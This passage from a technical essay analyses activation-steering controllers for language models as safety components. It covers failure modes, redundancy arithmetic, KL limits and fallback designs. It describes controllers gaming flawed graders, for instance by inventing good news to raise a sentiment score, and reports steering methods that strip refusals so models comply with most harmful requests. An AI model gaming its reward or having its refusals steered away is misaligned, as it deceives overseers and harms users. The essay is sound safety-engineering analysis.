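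The formula covers only errors that average to zero. The error in the refusal example is consistent, because the reward always leaves out harmless prompts, and adjusting a single number is enough to exploit it. A controller that reads each prompt has more ways to exploit a flawed grader, because it can choose the setting that the grader scores highest for each kind of question.

A few directions can also have a large effect on the output. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, the vector at the second-to-last layer mainly raised the probability of words that describe a process and symbols that structure text. If a grader favoured answers that merely looked methodical, a controller could use such a vector to raise its reward without improving the reasoning.

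In the summary experiments, raising the strength of the sentiment vector from 1 to 2 increased Llama-3.2-1B's average sentiment score from 0.20 to 0.79. A controller rewarded for that score would learn to steer harder, even if the model began to invent good news. Adding a check for factual accuracy would discourage this, but only as far as the check could detect invented facts. Designers would also need to choose which other side effects to penalize. Yang and colleagues found that the ranking of steering methods changed from one side effect to another, so a controller trained to avoid some side effects may still cause others.

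## Whether the controller is a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. NASA's *HR-31*, a safety rule for spacecraft that carry people, forbids any such part that could cause a catastrophe. It exempts parts such as the main structure, which engineers keep safe with approved standards and wide margins instead of backups. Whether a steering controller is a single point of failure depends on what the system has to do and how well the target model does it without steering.

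### Failing silent and failing active

The controller in *Guiding Giants* is a single point of failure in a product that relies on the model refusing jailbreaks. If it stopped working, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on jailbreaks would fall from 78.9% to 12.2%. If RISER's router stopped working, Qwen2.5-7B would still be usable, but its score on MATH would fall by 6.5 points, back to its level without steering.

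Engineers say a broken controller fails silent if it does nothing, and fails active if it still intervenes, but wrongly, for example by adding the wrong vector or adding the right one to a harmless request. NASA's *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2024) calls these loss and malfunction, and requires designers to work out the worst effect of each. It warns that designers may consider only the loss of a function and miss more dangerous failures that have happened in practice.

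Even a performance controller can do harm if it fails while running, so it may be a single point of failure even if switching it off is harmless. Cho and colleagues' MMLU policy lowered mathematics scores below those of the unsteered model. The vectors that Cao and colleagues derived from insecure code made models answer harmful requests they had previously refused.

The target's own safety determines which kind of failure matters more. Let w be the rate of harmful answers when the controller works, u the rate without steering and z the rate under a wrong intervention. If the controller fails silent on a share qₛ of requests and fails active on a share qₐ, the overall rate is

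harm = (1 − qₛ − qₐ) · w + qₛ · u + qₐ · z

Suppose a careful target has u = 5%, w = 1% and z = 80%. If the controller fails silent on 2% of requests, the overall rate is 1.08%. If it fails active on 2%, the rate is 2.58%. Both are better than the 5% without a controller, but the controller does more harm than good once active failures exceed about 5% of requests. For a careless target with u = 85%, w = 20% and z = 100%, the type of failure makes little difference: a 2% failure rate gives 21.3% if the failures are silent and 21.6% if they are active. Designers should therefore worry more about active failures when the target is safer without steering.

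### Compared with a fixed vector or fine-tuning

The controller is small, but it affects every answer, and a company may copy it into many products. A type of prompt that defeats the controller in one product would also defeat it in every other product that uses the same controller and target model. NASA describes the equivalent problem in spacecraft as the most insidious kind of failure. Every copy of a program encounters the same unexpected condition at the same time, so having several computers doesn't help.

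A small controller is also easy to alter. Changing a model's behaviour through its weights usually takes training, whereas a fixed-setting controller may be a list of five numbers. Altering those numbers would change the target's behaviour but not its weights, so checking only the weights would not reveal the change. Operators therefore have to protect the controller and the steering vectors as carefully as the model. NASA lists digital signatures among the ways to detect altered data.

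However, the alternatives can also fail everywhere at once. A fixed steering vector acts on every answer, and a company can copy a badly fine-tuned model into just as many products. An operator can switch off a faulty controller immediately, while a faulty fine-tuned model needs retraining or a return to an earlier version. Designers can also limit what a controller adds. RISER's router can only mix six known vectors at strengths between 0 and 2, whatever the prompt. Fine-tuning has no comparable limit. A log of the controller's settings can help researchers trace a failure.

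A small controller is easier to test, but less so than its size suggests, because testers also have to examine the larger model while it is being steered. If 1,000 test prompts produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate on similar prompts is below about 0.3%, which allows up to about 3,000 failures a day at a million daily requests. A controller that reads activations is also less predictable than a fixed vector, whose shift is known in advance, because it can pass every test and then apply a large shift to a type of prompt that nobody tried. It is still easier to contain than fine-tuned weights.

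Engineers sometimes accept single points of failure once they have identified them. The James Webb Space Telescope had 344 between its launch countdown and useful operation, according to Control Global's *Single Points Of Failure Pose Hidden Risks In Control Systems*, and it now works as intended. But losing the telescope would have meant losing money and science, and NASA is much stricter about them when lives are at stake.

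### The arithmetic of a second controller

The usual remedy for a single point of failure is a backup. If two controllers each miss 2% of harmful requests, and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.04% of them (0.02 × 0.02).

Independence is a strong assumption. The beta-factor model, which the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes in its handbook on risk assessment, splits each part's failure probability Q into two:

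Q = (1 − β) · Q + β · Q

The first term covers failures that affect one part alone, and the second covers failures with a cause that disables every part at once. For two controllers, the probability that both fail is approximately

[(1 − β) · Q]² + β · Q

If a tenth of failures share a cause, β is 0.1 and the probability that both controllers fail is 0.018² + 0.002 = 0.23%. That is almost six times the figure for independent controllers, and shared causes account for 86% of it. Adding a third controller only reduces the probability that all of them fail to 0.20%, and under this model no number of extra controllers can bring that probability below βQ, which is 0.2%.

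The beta-factor model understates the benefit of a third controller because it treats every shared cause as disabling all three. The NRC uses a more detailed model in its own assessments and recommends the beta-factor model mainly when data are scarce. If 90% of each controller's failures affect it alone, 7% affect it and one other, and 3% affect all three, the detailed model gives a 0.064% chance that all three fail. Nobody has measured these shares for steering controllers, so the beta-factor model is a reasonable starting point.

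A backup against silent failures can also increase active ones. Suppose each controller misses 2% of harmful requests and wrongly intervenes on 2% of harmless ones. The system can steer when either controller calls for it, only when both do, or when two out of three do:

| Rule | Missed, independent | Missed, β = 0.1 | Wrong interventions, independent | Wrong interventions, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
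| One controller | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Either of two | 0.04% | 0.23% | 3.96% | 3.77% |
| Both of two | 3.96% | 3.77% | 0.04% | 0.23% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.30% | 0.12% | 0.30% |

NASA describes this as a trade-off between availability (the ability to act at all) and integrity (the assurance that any action is correct or recognisably wrong). A vote among three controllers improves both, but it requires more computation and still depends heavily on β.

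Controllers usually output strengths rather than votes, so a system with several controllers can combine their outputs by taking the middle value. One of NASA's examples is a lander whose computers use the middle reading from three altimeters, so a single faulty altimeter can't pull the result outside the range of the other two. If three controllers propose strengths of 1, 1.2 and 8 for one vector, the middle value is 1.2 and the average is 3.4. Taking the middle value works less well when controllers mix several vectors. If three controllers each propose a strength of 2 for a different vector and 0 for the rest, the middle value for every vector is 0, and the system doesn't steer.

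### Why two controllers fail together

NASA groups components into fault containment regions to decide which ones can back each other up. A region contains all the components that a single fault could affect, usually because they share hardware such as a power supply. Any number of failures inside a region counts as one failure. A system that must survive one failure therefore needs its critical functions spread over at least two regions. NASA also looks for causes of failure that could affect more than one region, such as shared software.

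Two controllers that read the same activations and use the same concept basis are likely to fail on the same prompts. If the target represents a disguised harmful request in the same way as a harmless one, both controllers will classify it as harmless. If the basis lacks the necessary direction, neither can steer along it. If the refusal vector has little effect after a certain kind of prompt, the target will still comply even when both controllers choose the right strength. Training both on the same examples or the same reward adds more shared failures. A second controller that differs from the first only in its random starting weights therefore adds little redundancy.

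Designers can measure some of this dependence by running both controllers on the same labelled prompts and counting joint failures. If each controller fails on 2% of prompts, 10,000 prompts should produce about 4 joint failures when the failures are independent and about 23 when β = 0.1. But this measures β only for the kinds of prompt in the test. Unfamiliar prompts are likely to produce more joint failures, since controllers trained on the same data have the same gaps.

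A more independent backup would use different information and act differently. For example, a separate model could read the finished answer as text and block it, without using the target's activations or any steering vector. If it instead steered with the same basis as the controller, both would share every weakness of those vectors. NASA gives a similar warning about a manual override that relies on part of the same faulty software. Its example of a good backup is the Soyuz capsule, which can return to Earth on a simpler ballistic path if its main attitude control fails.

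### Limits on each intervention

The simplest safeguard is to cap each vector's strength after the controller has chosen its settings, which works even if the controller's output is absurd. One of Cao and colleagues' vectors was almost harmless at strength 1 but not at 2.5, so a cap of 1 would have prevented nearly all of the harm. The controller can still choose the wrong vector or the wrong sign within the permitted range. Several vectors within their individual caps can also add up to a harmful shift, so designers also need to cap the total.

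A limit on KL divergence restricts the effect on the target's word probabilities instead of the size of the shift. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, use one in a system that steers agents with vectors built from their past successes and failures. The program compares the next-token probabilities at several candidate strengths and picks

α* = the largest α for which KL(P ‖ P_α) ≤ ε

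where P is the unsteered distribution, P_α the steered one and ε the limit. The whole system raised Qwen3-8B's average score on four agent benchmarks from 30.6 to 36.3, while a fixed mean-difference vector lowered it to 22.8. These results don't show how much the limit contributed, because the system also builds a new vector for each task. Comparing the candidate strengths took about 130 milliseconds, nearly twice as long as the model took to process its prompt.

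A KL limit can block a protective intervention as easily as a harmful one. In the two-word example, the unsteered target refuses with a probability of 5%. Full-strength steering raises this to 73%, with a divergence of 1.07, and half strength raises it to 27%, with a divergence of 0.17. If ε is 0.25 and these are the only candidates, the program picks half strength, and the target will probably comply. Now suppose the unsteered target would refuse with a probability of 50%. A wrong intervention that lowers this to 20% has a divergence of 0.22, so the limit allows it. The limit therefore preserves whatever the target was already confident about. That suits a performance controller on a trustworthy target, but not a safety controller meant to override a target that confidently complies.

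Small changes can also build up over a long answer. A limit of 0.1 per token allows a total divergence of 20 over 200 tokens.

### Penalties for unnecessary change

RISER's training includes a light KL penalty. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, test a heavier kind of penalty in a method called MISVO. For each prompt, MISVO searches for a separate vector u at every token position and adds it just before the target computes its word scores. In each round, the target writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the program adjusts the vectors towards the better answers, minus a penalty. At each position, the penalty is proportional to

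½ uᵀFu = ½ × the variance of the changes in word scores

The unsteered probabilities weight the variance. Suppose two words each have a probability of 50%. Adding 1 to one word's score gives a penalty of 0.125, while adding 1 to both gives no penalty, because the probabilities stay the same. An ordinary penalty on the length of u would penalize both changes.

Entesari and colleagues compared several methods on 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Each method produced 256 answers per prompt, and the reward is that of the best answer:

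| Method | Best reward | Length of the shifts | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| Same search, no penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Same search, penalty on length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| AISP, a different search method | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best of 256 unsteered answers | 8.89 | – | – |

The penalty cut the divergence by 71% with no loss of reward. Penalising length kept the target much closer to its normal behaviour, but the best answer scored lower than sampling without steering. AISP's shifts were 5.5 times as long as those of the unpenalised search but caused less than twice the divergence, so a cap on length is a crude limit on effect. Entesari and colleagues report that MISVO had the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, though it tied with unsteered sampling in one of those six.

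The same reward model guided the search and scored the answers in the preference tests, so adding a penalty can't show whether the search exploited that model's mistakes. The penalty formula is also an approximation that holds only for small shifts. When steering raises the probability of "Sorry" from 5% to 73%, the true divergence from the unsteered probabilities is 1.66, but the formula gives 0.36. The penalty is therefore too small for the drastic changes that designers would most want to discourage.

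A large enough reward can also outweigh a penalty. MISVO applies its penalty on every prompt because it runs a new search each time. If designers used the penalty only to train a controller, it would not apply to unfamiliar prompts after training, so they would still need a limit that operates while the controller runs.

### Doing nothing by default

A system can check the controller's output before using it to steer the target. For example, it can check that the output arrived on time, that the strengths are within range and that the activations resemble those in the controller's training data. If any check fails, the program sets every strength to zero, so the target runs unsteered instead of being steered wrongly. This suits a controller meant to improve performance.

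In *Latent Reward Steering*, using a gate to steer only some tokens worked better than steering every token, which is some evidence for steering less often. But the gate selected tokens where steering might help and did not test whether the controller was broken.

If a safety controller fails and the default is to do nothing, the protection is lost. The default could instead be to decline the request or to apply a fixed, tested refusal vector. Declining is safer, but every false alarm then denies someone a harmless answer. Checks on the controller's output also can't catch a plausible mistake, such as a steering strength of 0.1 when the request needed 1. NASA notes that designers usually have to favour either catching every faulty component or never shutting down a healthy one, because the signs of failure are ambiguous.

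### A hand-designed controller as a fallback

The fallback could also come from ordinary control engineering. A thermostat that turns up the heat in proportion to how cold a room is will settle somewhat below the desired temperature if the room constantly loses heat. Engineers fix this with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which also responds to accumulated past errors and to how quickly the error is changing. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply this rule across the layers of a language model:

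u(k) = K_p · r(k) + K_i · [r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + K_d · [r(k) − r(k − 1)]

Here u(k) is the steering vector at layer k, and r(k) is the average difference at that layer between activations for wanted and unwanted text. Designers choose the three gains, K_p, K_i and K_d. Suppose that along one direction r(k) is 4, 3 and 2 at three successive layers, and the gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The shift at the third layer is then 2 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.05 × (−1) = 2.65.

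The integral term corrects errors that keep coming back. Without it, if steering removes half of the difference at every layer but each layer adds 1 back, the difference settles at 2. The integral term sums the differences across layers, and this sum grows until it cancels the constant addition.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. It reduced toxicity from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama3-8B. MMLU scores fell from 53.1 to 51.3 on Gemma and from 65.3 to 64.5 on Llama. Most of the benefit came from proportional steering, since the same layer-by-layer method without the integral and derivative terms reduced toxicity to 0.68% on Gemma and 1.21% on Llama. The difference between the two methods on Gemma is smaller than the variation between runs.

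Nguyen and colleagues compute the differences from training examples, so every new prompt gets the same vectors and the method, despite its name, doesn't monitor the answer as the target writes it. One advantage of this as a fallback is that an unfamiliar prompt can't make the program choose an extreme strength. But the vectors can't adapt if they have too little effect on a particular prompt. They also act on the same residual stream as the learned controller's vectors, and if designers build both from the same examples, any flaws in those examples affect both.

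Nguyen and colleagues prove that the integral term cancels only the part of a disturbance that steering can counteract through the next layer, so some error can remain. In their tests, a high integral gain made steering unstable when the proportional gain was low, though a small derivative term usually corrected this. The method also steers toward whatever goal its examples define. When the researchers used it to remove refusals, five models with 3 to 27 billion parameters complied with 76% to 95% of harmful requests. If someone reversed the examples by mistake, the fallback would keep steering the model, but in the wrong direction.

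A fallback helps only if something detects that the main controller has failed. Suppose the main controller fails on 2% of requests, the checks detect 80% of those failures, and the fallback fails on 10% of the requests passed to it. The share of requests left unprotected is

0.02 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.56%

A perfect fallback would reduce this only to 0.40%. Raising detection from 80% to 95% while keeping the imperfect fallback would reduce it to 0.29%.
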